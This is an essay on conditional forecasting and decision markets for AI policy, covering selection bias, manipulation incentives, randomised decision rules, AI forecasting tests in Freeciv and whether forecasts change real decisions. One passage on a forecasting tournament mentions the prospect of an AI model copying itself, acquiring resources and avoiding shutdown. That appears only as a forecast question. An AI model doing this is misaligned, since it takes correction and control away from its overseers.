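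The contract's price was a reasonable estimate of how often coin B lands heads in the cases where the organiser flips it. An official makes a mistake only if she treats 90 cents as the chance of heads if she chose coin B now. She could easily make the same mistake with an AI bill if a confidential safety report were due before the vote, because today's price conditional on the bill passing would mostly reflect cases where the report favoured it.

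Traders in one play-money market did respond to these incentives, but the case was designed to make them obvious. The result doesn't show how large the bias would be for an actual policy, where traders might not know what information was coming. The market's closing prices were also right, so a decision based on them would have been sound.

Dynomight's second case removes that safeguard. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 he closes the markets and flips the coin with the higher price, on a 2 he reveals the truth about coin B, and otherwise he does nothing. He is equally likely to reveal the truth first or close the markets first, so *q* is 50% and coin B is worth about 74 cents. If the markets close first, he flips coin B even though coin A is better. The loss is only one percentage point, but by the same calculation he would choose coin B whenever its chance of being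 all heads was above 43%. Hanson agrees that basing decisions on a naive reading of such prices would be a mistake.

### Hanson's remedies

Hanson doesn't think the problem is common. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he imagines a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Speculators know only the range of possible share prices under each option, while the people deciding know the exact figures. In his worst case, the speculators' information favours dismissal but their conditional prices favour keeping her, because they expect the company to keep her only when that is the better choice. He then varies the correlation between the two share prices and finds that conditional prices rarely rank the options wrongly. This is mildly reassuring, but the result comes from a set of diagrams, so it doesn't show how often governments know things that traders don't.

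His main reply is that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect. Two solutions are to let the market make the decision and to let people with inside information trade. Geodesic's organisers relied on both when they declined to choose any research projects at random. For decisions about frontier models, the best-informed people usually work at the labs, and their employers may forbid them to trade. Abaluck's AI evaluators would avoid this problem by reading the lab's records, but they still couldn't know what a regulator might learn next month.

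Hanson also wants the decision to come at a clear moment. The organisers would measure prices over a short, announced period and pay more for information just beforehand, so that no important information emerged between the measurement and the decision. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a separate market before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options. A government considering an AI pause could ask traders every month to compare pausing now, ruling out a pause and waiting another month. April's prices for all three options would reflect an incident in March. But the government would choose to wait in most months and the exchange would refund all bets on the other two, so traders would have little reason to study them.

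His third suggestion is to reject at random about 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise accept. This does less harm than sometimes adopting proposals that traders think are bad. It also creates some rejections from which traders can infer nothing about the proposal, which should make the price given rejection more accurate.

How much random rejection helps depends on how certain acceptance is. If a proposal has a 50% chance of winning, 50% of cases end in ordinary rejection and 2.5% in random rejection, so only about 1 rejection in 21 is random and the price hardly changes. If the proposal has a 99% chance of winning, about five rejections in six are random. The remedy therefore works best just before the decision, when the result is almost clear. Hanson acknowledges that it doesn't correct the price given adoption. A reader of his post asked whether the bets should count only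 when the choice was random. That would remove the bias, but the exchange would have to cancel the bets at least 95% of the time.

### A bias from inside the market

Critics of futarchy argued in 2026 that letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the bias in conditional forecasts, because the market can produce that bias by itself. Each trader knows things that the others don't. If the market approves a policy, a trader can infer something about what the others know, and she should allow for this in the price she pays.

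Suppose a bill would require new AI safeguards and raise a national welfare index by 5 points whether AI turns out to be fairly safe or dangerous. Without the bill, the index will be 80 if AI is safe and 40 if it is dangerous, and the two are equally likely. Expected welfare is therefore 65 with the bill and 60 without it. But traders expect the market to approve the bill with a probability of 70% if AI is dangerous and only 30% if it is safe, so approval is evidence that AI is dangerous. Expected welfare given approval is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 + 5 = 57, and expected welfare given rejection is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68. Prices that match these forecasts would lead the market to reject the bill, even though it would raise welfare by 5 points.

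Deciding 5% of cases by coin toss would barely change this. The approval probabilities would become 69% and 31%, and the prices would become 57.4 and 67.6.

This argument assumes a link between approval and danger but doesn't explain why the link would persist. If welfare contracts traded at 57 with the bill and 68 without it, the market would reject the bill whether or not AI was dangerous. Rejection would then be no evidence about the danger, and a contract on welfare without the bill would be worth only 60. A trader who understood this could profit from correcting the prices. She could buy contracts on welfare with the bill at 57, push their price above 60, and expect them to be worth 65.

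To do so, she would need plenty of money and some confidence that other traders didn't know more than she did. If they might know more, she couldn't be sure what it meant when they left her price unchanged. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when information is scattered and everyone's own estimate is poor, which is also when an official would most want to consult a market. These conditions are common in AI policy. Hanson accepts that theory has limits here and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

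### When forecasters gain by lying

Refunds can also reward dishonest forecasts. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who will hire one of two programmers. The markets currently put programmer A's chance of finishing a project on time at 60% and programmer B's at 80%. An expert believes that A's chance is 70% and agrees with the market about B.

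If the expert honestly raises A's forecast to 70%, the manager still hires B, the market on A is void, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and she is paid for improving A's forecast. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule with *b* = 50,000, she would expect to make about $1,080. She loses no money on her false forecast about B, because nobody will find out how B would have done. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* calls this "ex-post costless manipulation".

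The expert doesn't care which programmer gets the job. She lies only because the manager can check one forecast and not the other. So excluding people with a stake in the decision, such as AI companies and campaigners, wouldn't be enough to ensure honest forecasts in a decision market.

In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can fully solve this problem if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. A scoring rule can give a single expert an incentive to reveal the best option, but when several experts forecast in turn, some will sometimes gain by misreporting. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision rule that gives at least one option no chance of being chosen.

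Their remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide the reward for each forecast by the chance that its option is chosen. Suppose the manager hires A with probability *d* and B with probability 1 − *d*. The expert's forecast about A earns a reward only if A is hired, but that reward is divided by *d*, so *d* cancels out of her expected reward. The same happens for B with 1 − *d*. Her expected reward is therefore what she would get if the manager could check both forecasts, and she can't raise it by influencing who gets hired.

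*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns this into tradable contracts. If an option has a 5% chance of being selected, a winning contract pays $20 instead of $1, and traders get no refund if the decision-maker picks another option. Someone who believes a safeguard has a 70% chance of working would value the contract at 0.05 × 0.7 × $20, or 70 cents, which matches her estimate, but if she bought it at that price she would lose her money 96.5% of the time.

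Scaling the payouts also removes the bias that the critics described. Suppose the final prices lead to a lottery that gives the AI safeguards bill a 70% chance of approval if AI is dangerous and a 30% chance if it is safe. With the bill, welfare is 45 in the dangerous case and 85 in the safe one. If the two cases are equally likely, a contract on welfare with the bill has an expected payout of 0.5 × 0.7 × 45/0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 85/0.3 = 65, the correct causal figure. Tossing a coin occasionally while keeping ordinary refunds left the price at 57.4, so most of the correction comes from scaling the payouts.

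The sponsor bears the risk of these larger payouts. With *b* = 50,000 and two outcomes, a 5% chance of selection raises the sponsor's maximum loss from about $34,700 to about $693,000, and a 1% chance raises it to almost $3.5 million. Chen and colleagues prove that this maximum grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

### Could a government leave an AI policy to chance?

Chen and colleagues admit that their manager has a credibility problem, because after learning that B is faster, she has no reason to risk hiring A. A government would find it even harder to be credible. If the forecasts showed that a model was likely to help terrorists make a weapon, officials would still have to decide by lottery whether to release it, and abide by the result.

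If traders doubted that officials would follow the random draw, the prices would be wrong again. Suppose the official chance of releasing the model is 5%, but traders expect the government to overrule half of the draws for release. Traders would then put the chance of release at 2.5%, so a contract that pays $20 would trade at half the price it should, and a 70% forecast would appear as a price of 35 cents instead of 70 cents.

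Randomising also means sometimes giving up a good policy. The licensing bill in the earlier futarchy example prevented an expected $8 billion of harm. If the bill itself cost nothing, a 5% chance of rejecting it at random would cost society $400 million on average. That might be worth paying for much better information about a long series of similar bills, but a country makes few decisions as large as whether to pause frontier AI.

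Random choice is much easier to defend for small, repeated decisions that officials can reverse. A regulator with enough staff to audit only some AI models could choose a few at random, and a funder could give every plausible safety project at least a small chance of a grant. A government could also introduce a reporting rule for a random half of mid-sized developers a year before the rest. Each would also be an experiment, so officials could compare the forecasts with what happened. There are only a few frontier labs, though, so officials would need many years to learn much from choosing among them at random. A rule for one lab could also change how the others behave.

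*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes a way to avoid choosing by lottery. The decision-maker obtains her own private evidence about an option and pays experts for predicting what that evidence shows. She can check their predictions whichever option she picks, so they gain nothing by steering her choice, and she is free to pick the best one. A regulator could commission a secret test of a safeguard, ask experts to forecast the result, and use both the forecasts and the result to decide whether to require the safeguard.

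The evidence must be related to how well the option would work. With a poor safety test, the experts would earn money for accurately predicting a misleading result. The regulator must also report the evidence honestly, and the experts must not collude or find out the result. Wang and Pfeiffer tested the method only in simulations, where each piece of evidence was right two-thirds of the time.

### Asking for the causal forecast directly

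An organiser can ask a panel directly what would happen if a government imposed a policy, because panels don't have to cancel bets. Karger and colleagues did roughly this when they asked economists how six policies would change GDP and employment. The question should say why the policy happens. If panellists are told to "suppose Congress passes a licensing law", they may imagine the crisis that led to it. Supposing that a lottery selects the law avoids this. But nobody can score the answers properly, since only one version of history will happen.

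The organiser can also divide the question into parts, as in the table about pauses. Panellists would estimate the chance of a serious incident and the chance of disaster for each of the four combinations of incident and pause. The organiser would combine these into causal estimates of 6% and 10%. An official who disagreed could see whether they disagreed about the incident or the pause.

Each added yes-or-no background variable doubles the number of questions. Ten variables have 1,024 combinations, and forecasting each one with and without the policy takes 2,048 forecasts. No human panel would answer them all, but an AI forecaster could do so fairly cheaply. At least one forecasting company already tries something like this, although no study has shown how well it works. The method can't correct for a confounder that nobody thought to include, such as a classified report that only the officials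 have seen.

AI companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that its system forecasts the cases with and without the condition together to keep them consistent. This is useful because the two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each case, should average to the overall forecast. The figures in the table about pauses are consistent in this way, since 0.2 × 16.5% + 0.8 × 6.25% gives the overall disaster rate of 8.3%. They would still mislead an official about the effect of a pause, so consistency can't show that a forecast is causal.

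AI's success on ordinary forecasting questions may not extend to conditional ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around 2025, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the condition. In 2026 its researchers expected gradual improvement, but still thought AI was worse than the best superforecasters on such questions.

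### Replaying history in Freeciv

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests AI forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. An AI model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen between turns 90 and 270. The researchers can also copy the saved game, change one thing and run the new version, which they can't do with the real world. This gives them a correct answer for P(outcome | do(change)), which they can use to score a causal forecast.

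The two changes tested were switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models forecast the altered game better when given information about the change. The improvements were small, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

A separate check on Claude Opus 4.5 is less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the change and not just to the word "if". But answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so responding to the change seems to have made its forecasts much worse. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, too small to settle how well AI forecasts the effects of decisions.

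Sudden shocks also caused errors in the forecasts. At the longest horizons, the amount of gold in a treasury fell about half the time below a level that models had given it only a 10% chance of falling below. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of the same game, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that could grow faster and faster and then collapse after a war or a change of regime. An official asking about AI disasters would be asking about this kind of shock.

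In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with eleven models and 475 simulated worlds. They made eleven kinds of change to saved games, such as altering a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to its neighbours, and compared each changed game with an unchanged copy. They also made placebo changes, which should have had almost no effect.

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance in the main setting, but all eleven predicted the size less accurately than if they had assumed no effect at all. Li and colleagues give a score of 1 for predicting every effect exactly and 0 for always predicting no effect. If a change adds 10 units and a model predicts 25, the error is 1.5 times the true effect and the score is −0.5. The models' scores ranged from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b.

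The cause was overreaction. The models revised their forecasts about as much for placebo changes as for real ones, and even when they got the direction right, 17% to 35% of their predictions were more than twice the true effect. Chance differences between runs of the game don't explain this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 without help and +0.13 with extra tools and a manual of the game's rules. This suggests the models did poorly partly because they didn't know how the game works, and nobody can write such a manual for AI policy.

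Li and colleagues also had four models advise another AI player. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 improved the player's plans by 1.40 and 1.28 points. Advice from Kimi K3 made them 0.66 points worse, even though Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasts. With four advisers and 36 worlds, this result is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to choose an AI adviser by ForecastBench ranking alone.

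A game with fixed rules and computer-controlled players is much simpler than a government dealing with AI companies, and newer models may do better. For now, an official could reasonably give some weight to an AI forecast of whether a safeguard would reduce incidents, but much less to an estimate of how many incidents the safeguard would prevent. She needs that number to weigh the safeguard against its cost. She could check for overreaction by also requesting a forecast for a placebo, such as renaming the agency that enforces the safeguard. If renaming the agency lowers the forecast number of incidents as much as the safeguard does, she should ignore both figures.

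## Whether decision-makers act on forecasts

An accurate forecast of a safeguard's effect doesn't help if officials would have made the same choice without it. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch argues that donors connected to effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting but can't point to decisions it has demonstrably improved. Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, so he would gain status if people found forecasting useful. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that forecasts have influenced important decisions, but that much of this influence is confidential.

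### How much donors have spent

Abramovitch says he added up grants from the spreadsheets of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* page listed 31 grants worth more than $44 million. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in February 2025 the funder awarded FRI $10.08 million over three years, which is probably included in that total.

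The $100 million figure is plausible but unconfirmed. One reader put the fund's grants for 2025 at $15.9 million. Even if none of that were part of the $44 million, the total would be about $60 million, so the other $40 million would have to come from other donors or from grants outside the forecasting programme. That is possible, because Open Philanthropy began supporting forecasting in 2015 but made it a separate programme only in 2024. Abramovitch also wrote mistakenly that the Swift Centre, which advises organisations on using forecasts, had received millions of dollars. The centre replied that it earns most of its income from clients.

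The total also depends on what counts as forecasting. Another reader guessed that donors concerned with AI and the long-term future spend about $10 million a year on it, but reached that figure only by including METR's tests of AI models and the *AI 2027* scenario. Anyone who includes such projects in the cost of forecasting should also include them when judging its influence.

Rosenberg argues that governments and donors spend many billions of dollars on AI policy, so it makes sense to spend a small fraction of that on better forecasts. By this reasoning, $100 million spent on forecasting would pay for itself if it made $10 billion of other spending 1% more effective. But nobody has measured whether forecasting has made other spending more effective, and Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a small guessed percentage by a huge sum.

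Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 but still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but expected at least $5 million in such grants in 2026 or 2027.

### What outsiders can check

Rosenberg's examples of influence differ greatly in how much the public can verify:

| Example | What outsiders can check |
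|---|---|
| A $25 million programme of grants for AI benchmarks | The funder's call for proposals cites an FRI tournament as part of its reasoning |
| Citations in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, RAND reports and major newspapers | Writers used FRI's work, but readers may not have decided anything differently |
| Presentations to the US Congressional Budget Office and to American and British government bodies working on AI | Very little, because FRI can't share most of the details |
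| Advice on AI companies' safety policies, to US national security officials and to Coefficient Giving's grantmakers | Almost nothing |

The confidentiality is understandable, since an AI company may not want outsiders to know how it assesses the risk of biological weapons. Rosenberg says FRI has instead described these cases to its funders and let them judge the value. But funders who have already paid for the work are not the most independent judges, and other donors can't check their conclusions.

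Advice can also influence a policy without improving it. A reader pointed out that superforecasters have put the risk of extinction from AI very low, and suggested that FRI's advice could have made companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the advice has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists largely agree. That weakens the objection, but an outsider would need to see a policy before and after the advice to settle it.

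The Swift Centre similarly says it has helped frontier AI companies with decisions and is advising a British minister's team on a central policy. Clients pay for such work, which is some evidence that they find it useful, but companies have also paid for forecasts and then ignored them.

### The benchmark programme

The best-documented case began with a disagreement that FRI's 2022 tournament, the XPT, did not resolve. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a median 7.5% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected nearly the same scores on existing tests, with the best AI reaching about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU by 2030. Open Philanthropy cites the tournament's results in its call for proposals.

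A high score on either test couldn't show which group was right about extinction, because both groups expected one. In a follow-up project, FRI found that a more useful question was whether testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI model could devise ways to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group gave this a 28.3% chance and the sceptics 1%. A "yes" would favour the worried group by 28 to 1, while a "no" would favour the sceptics by only about 1.4 to 1.

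Open Philanthropy decided to pay for harder tests of AI agents. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced grants of $300,000 to $3 million per project for benchmarks that measured how well agents could carry out important real-world tasks. The funder wanted at least some tasks that would take a human expert several hours, and scores that would rise gradually as models improved. It closed the programme in July 2024 after awarding $25 million, including $2.9 million to Stanford University for a test of AI's hacking abilities.

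Rosenberg says FRI heard that the XPT had influenced how Open Philanthropy conceived and launched the programme. The written record supports him. In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy cited the tournament and thanked FRI's Ezra Karger for comments on a draft. But it also relied on AI researchers' criticism of existing benchmarks, so it might have funded similar work without the tournament. The tournament may have affected which benchmarks Open Philanthropy wanted more than whether it funded any.

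The forecasts turned out much too low, but they were still useful here because people with opposite views about extinction gave the same forecasts. An organisation can therefore use a forecasting tournament to learn which evidence would resolve a dispute, even when the forecasts are poor.

It is harder to say whether the $25 million was well spent. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that better benchmarks could speed up the development of dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were larger. A critic later noted that at least two grants went to professors who were developing AI agents.

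### Governments that already had forecasts

Governments began experimenting with crowd forecasting long before the current interest in AI. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compares the accuracy of professional analysts' reports with that of a prediction market open to people across an intelligence community. According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), crowd forecasts are often more accurate than traditional intelligence analysis. Yet US intelligence agencies have not systematically included crowd forecasts in their reports.

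Samotin and colleagues interviewed national security professionals and identified three main barriers to using forecasts: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and a lack of knowledge about forecasting platforms. Training could help people who don't know about the platforms. But greater accuracy would do little to persuade an official who doesn't want a probability, and it might increase resistance from analysts who see the platform as a rival.

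In December 2024, advocates were still trying to persuade US intelligence agencies to use crowd forecasting. That month, the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommended it to the office that oversees those agencies. It quotes Jason Matheny, then head of RAND, who called the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan multi-trillion-dollar decisions and said that forecasts even one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions. The added accuracy would be worth that much only if leaders changed their decisions in response.

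Britain created its own tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used public information to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that in its first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. About 200 took part each month, with 30 to 40 questions open at a time. The site ranked forecasters by accuracy.

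INFER, which ran the largest forecasting programme supporting the US government, reported that the Cosmic Bazaar programme had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023 (INFER, 2023). The two programmes agreed to ask their forecasters identical questions, on topics including AI, biofuels and the future of the internet, and compare the answers. INFER closed the joint project in January 2024. INFER's website now belongs to the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

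These programmes show that a government can get thousands of people to make forecasts and can measure who forecasts well. They provide much less evidence about what ministers did with the results. Cosmic Bazaar may still have improved intelligence analysis by making participants state their views precisely, which was one of its purposes, but we can't tell from the number of forecasts whether it did.

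### Forecasts that managers didn't want

Adam Siegel has sold forecasting systems for twenty years, first through Inkling Markets, which he founded in 2006, and then through Cultivate Labs. The two firms have worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. When he checked their records in 2026, he found that clients had cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the forecasts. These problems reinforce each other, since employees have little reason to make forecasts that nobody uses. He found no client that had cancelled because the forecasts weren't accurate enough or the software was poor.

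Siegel says he has watched organisations ignore strikingly accurate forecasts of product demand, late launches, budget overruns and customer service failures. Managers would have had to admit a mistake or give up some control to act on them. They welcomed forecasts that supported their plans and ignored the rest.

The salesman has a reason to blame his customers instead of his product, and they may not have told him why they really left. But he also admits that customers often got little from what he sold them, even though this reflects badly on his company. Samotin and colleagues' interviews point to similar obstacles in government.

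Siegel also thinks critics underestimate what it costs to influence a government. A supplier may need former senior officials to arrange meetings, and then wait months for a contract that turns out to be impossible under procurement rules. An $8 million grant pays for little of this work. The expense may explain why some grants achieved little, but it also makes similar grants less attractive.

He now presents forecasts as part of a small set of scenarios, alongside the decisions leaders will face in each, because a figure like 63% on its own rarely holds their attention. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge knows of no important institution that would respond differently to 63% and 65%. When the grantmaker recently investigated a grant for a forecasting team at a security think tank, most interviewees thought the main benefit would come from the process, which makes colleagues ask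 precise questions and find out where they disagree. If so, critics who look only for decisions that followed a published forecast will miss some of the value.

Siegel also wants leaders to agree beforehand how a forecast will affect a decision. A forecast trigger formalizes that agreement and would make it harder for a manager to dismiss an unwelcome forecast. Some officials would resist giving a forecast that much power. At the Harvard Kennedy School panel in June 2026, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said she wanted predictions to inform her up to the point of decision, but wanted a human to remain responsible for the decision. A trigger that requires an audit or a meeting would fit that preference better than one that automatically imposes a pause.

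### Large markets with small effects

In January 2026 Scott Alexander asked in *Mantic Monday* why prediction markets had changed society so little. He had expected large markets on world events to be revolutionary, and they now existed. For example, traders had put $6 million into a Polymarket question on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would lose power by the end of the month, and the price implied a 20% chance. Alexander considered this accurate and helpful for understanding the protests in Iran, but he saw no great effect on anyone's decisions.

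Alexander offers several explanations. People may not have caught on yet, since most news reports about the protests didn't mention the market. Officials may benefit only slightly from knowing whether a leader's chance of falling is 20% or 40%. Public debate may have improved without anyone noticing. Or the markets may cover the wrong questions. He would like to know whether AI will be misaligned, and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. Such questions are often conditional, distant or hard to settle, and platforms can make more money from sports.

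The experience of governments and companies suggests that better questions wouldn't be enough to make decision-makers act on forecasts. Siegel's clients could ask about their own budgets and products, and many still ignored the answers. However, their managers had careers to protect, so a newspaper reader or a small charity might respond differently.

Financial firms have the opposite incentives. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Veniamin Veselovsky, co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, says hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers because they can act fast if they expect to make money. Sempere (2026) writes in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that prediction markets "struggle to be connected to real world decisions". He contrasts them with the stock market, where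 an investor who expects a company to succeed can buy part of it and share in the gains. An official who thinks a safeguard will work still has to persuade colleagues, and may get no credit for preventing a disaster because nobody sees it happen.

### AI forecasts for donors and governments

AI could remove some practical obstacles to using forecasts. Rosenberg expects it to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, and to let officials use confidential documents and ask the exact questions they care about. This would help officials who want an answer and can't get one, but it would do less for organisations whose leaders don't want to hear the answer. Those leaders might find a private AI forecast even easier to ignore than one made by hundreds of their employees.

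The Straits Times reports that the British government has used Mantic, an AI forecasting company that also sends a large American firm scenarios for future regulation. The questions Mantic answered for the government and any decisions that resulted are not public, so this is better evidence of the government's interest in forecasts than of their influence on its decisions.

A more open example comes from FutureSearch, which in summer 2026 published forecasts for 18 AI safety projects seeking donations. For each project, its system estimated the chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the requested sum or all of it. Success meant that by the end of 2028 a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. The exact test varied:

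| Project and outcome | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US support its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Transluce: two leading AI labs or safety institutes document using its tools in official tests | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp: recognised safety organisations adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
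| Timaeus: two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
| Tarbell Center: official government proceedings twice cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

ControlAI had the largest gain of the 18, at 31 percentage points, but a full donation buys about 3 points per $100,000 for ControlAI and 20 for AI Safety Camp. The two outcomes aren't equally valuable, so a donor choosing between them also has to decide how much 250 politicians' signatures are worth compared with two pieces of research that other groups adopt.

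The outcome measure also favours projects that receive public recognition. FutureSearch found that many organisations already use Transluce's tools privately, but that AI labs rarely name such tools in official documents. A project could therefore improve a lab's safety tests and still fail on this measure. FRI's confidential advice to AI companies would fail for the same reason. A donor who relied on the measure would therefore undervalue the kind of influence Rosenberg describes.

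FutureSearch did not record what donors had planned to give before they saw the forecasts, so if ControlAI now raises $1 million, nobody can tell whether the forecasts helped. Most of the estimated gains cannot be checked either, because each project will receive only one level of funding. AI systems have tended to exaggerate the effects of changes in strategy games, which is a reason to treat a 31-point gain cautiously. For now, the background research may be more useful than the forecasts, since news such as Timaeus's merger can change a donor's mind even without a probability estimate.

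### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The simplest test would be to record a decision before and after the decision-maker sees a forecast. A grantmaker could write down which projects she would fund, read the forecasts, and then choose again. Coefficient Giving's staff already predict the results of their grants, so this would add only one step. But she might change her mind just because she had thought about the projects for longer.

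A randomised trial avoids this problem. Every grantmaker would get the same background information and time to reconsider, but only half would see the forecasts. If 20% of decisions change without forecasts and 30% change with them, a trial would need about 290 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large funder could run a trial that large, but FutureSearch's 18 proposals would be far too few.

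It is much harder to show that the new decisions are better. Suppose 30% of grants normally succeed, forecasts change one grant decision in ten, and the grants chosen instead succeed 50% of the time. Overall success would rise only from 30% to 32%, and a trial would need about 8,400 grants in each group to detect the difference.

A funder could get the answer from far fewer grants by having each grantmaker choose once without forecasts and once with them. Where the two choices differed, a coin toss would decide which project got the money. About 90 grants to projects chosen with forecasts and 90 to projects chosen without them would be enough. If forecasts change one choice in ten, the trial would need about 1,800 grants in total, compared with 16,800 in the larger trial. The coin toss is also easier to defend when the same grantmaker has preferred each project once.

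Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, said in the discussion of Abramovitch's essay that she is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect real decisions, and that she knew of no other such trial. She hasn't published results, so for now the evidence in this dispute consists of case studies and the opinions of people who work in the field.

Vivalt also described a use of forecasts whose effect on a decision is easy to see. Before running an experiment, researchers have to estimate the size of the effect they are looking for to work out how many participants they need. If forecasters expect an effect half as large as the researchers assumed, the experiment needs about four times as many people. Vivalt says she would no longer run an experiment without such forecasts. In her research, averaging several people's forecasts reduced the mean squared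 error by about 60%, and further adjustments brought the total reduction to 84%. The researchers want these forecasts, know how to use them and don't have to persuade a reluctant manager.

Decisions about frontier AI models are too rare for a trial, but a company could still record, before seeing a forecast, whether it planned to release a model and with which safeguards, then note any changes afterwards. An independent auditor could read these records and publish how many decisions changed, and whether the safeguards became stricter or looser, without revealing anything about the models. Vivalt has offered to describe her own confidential cases privately to an outside observer. If FRI and its clients agreed to do the same, donors could check whether the influence Rosenberg describes is real.
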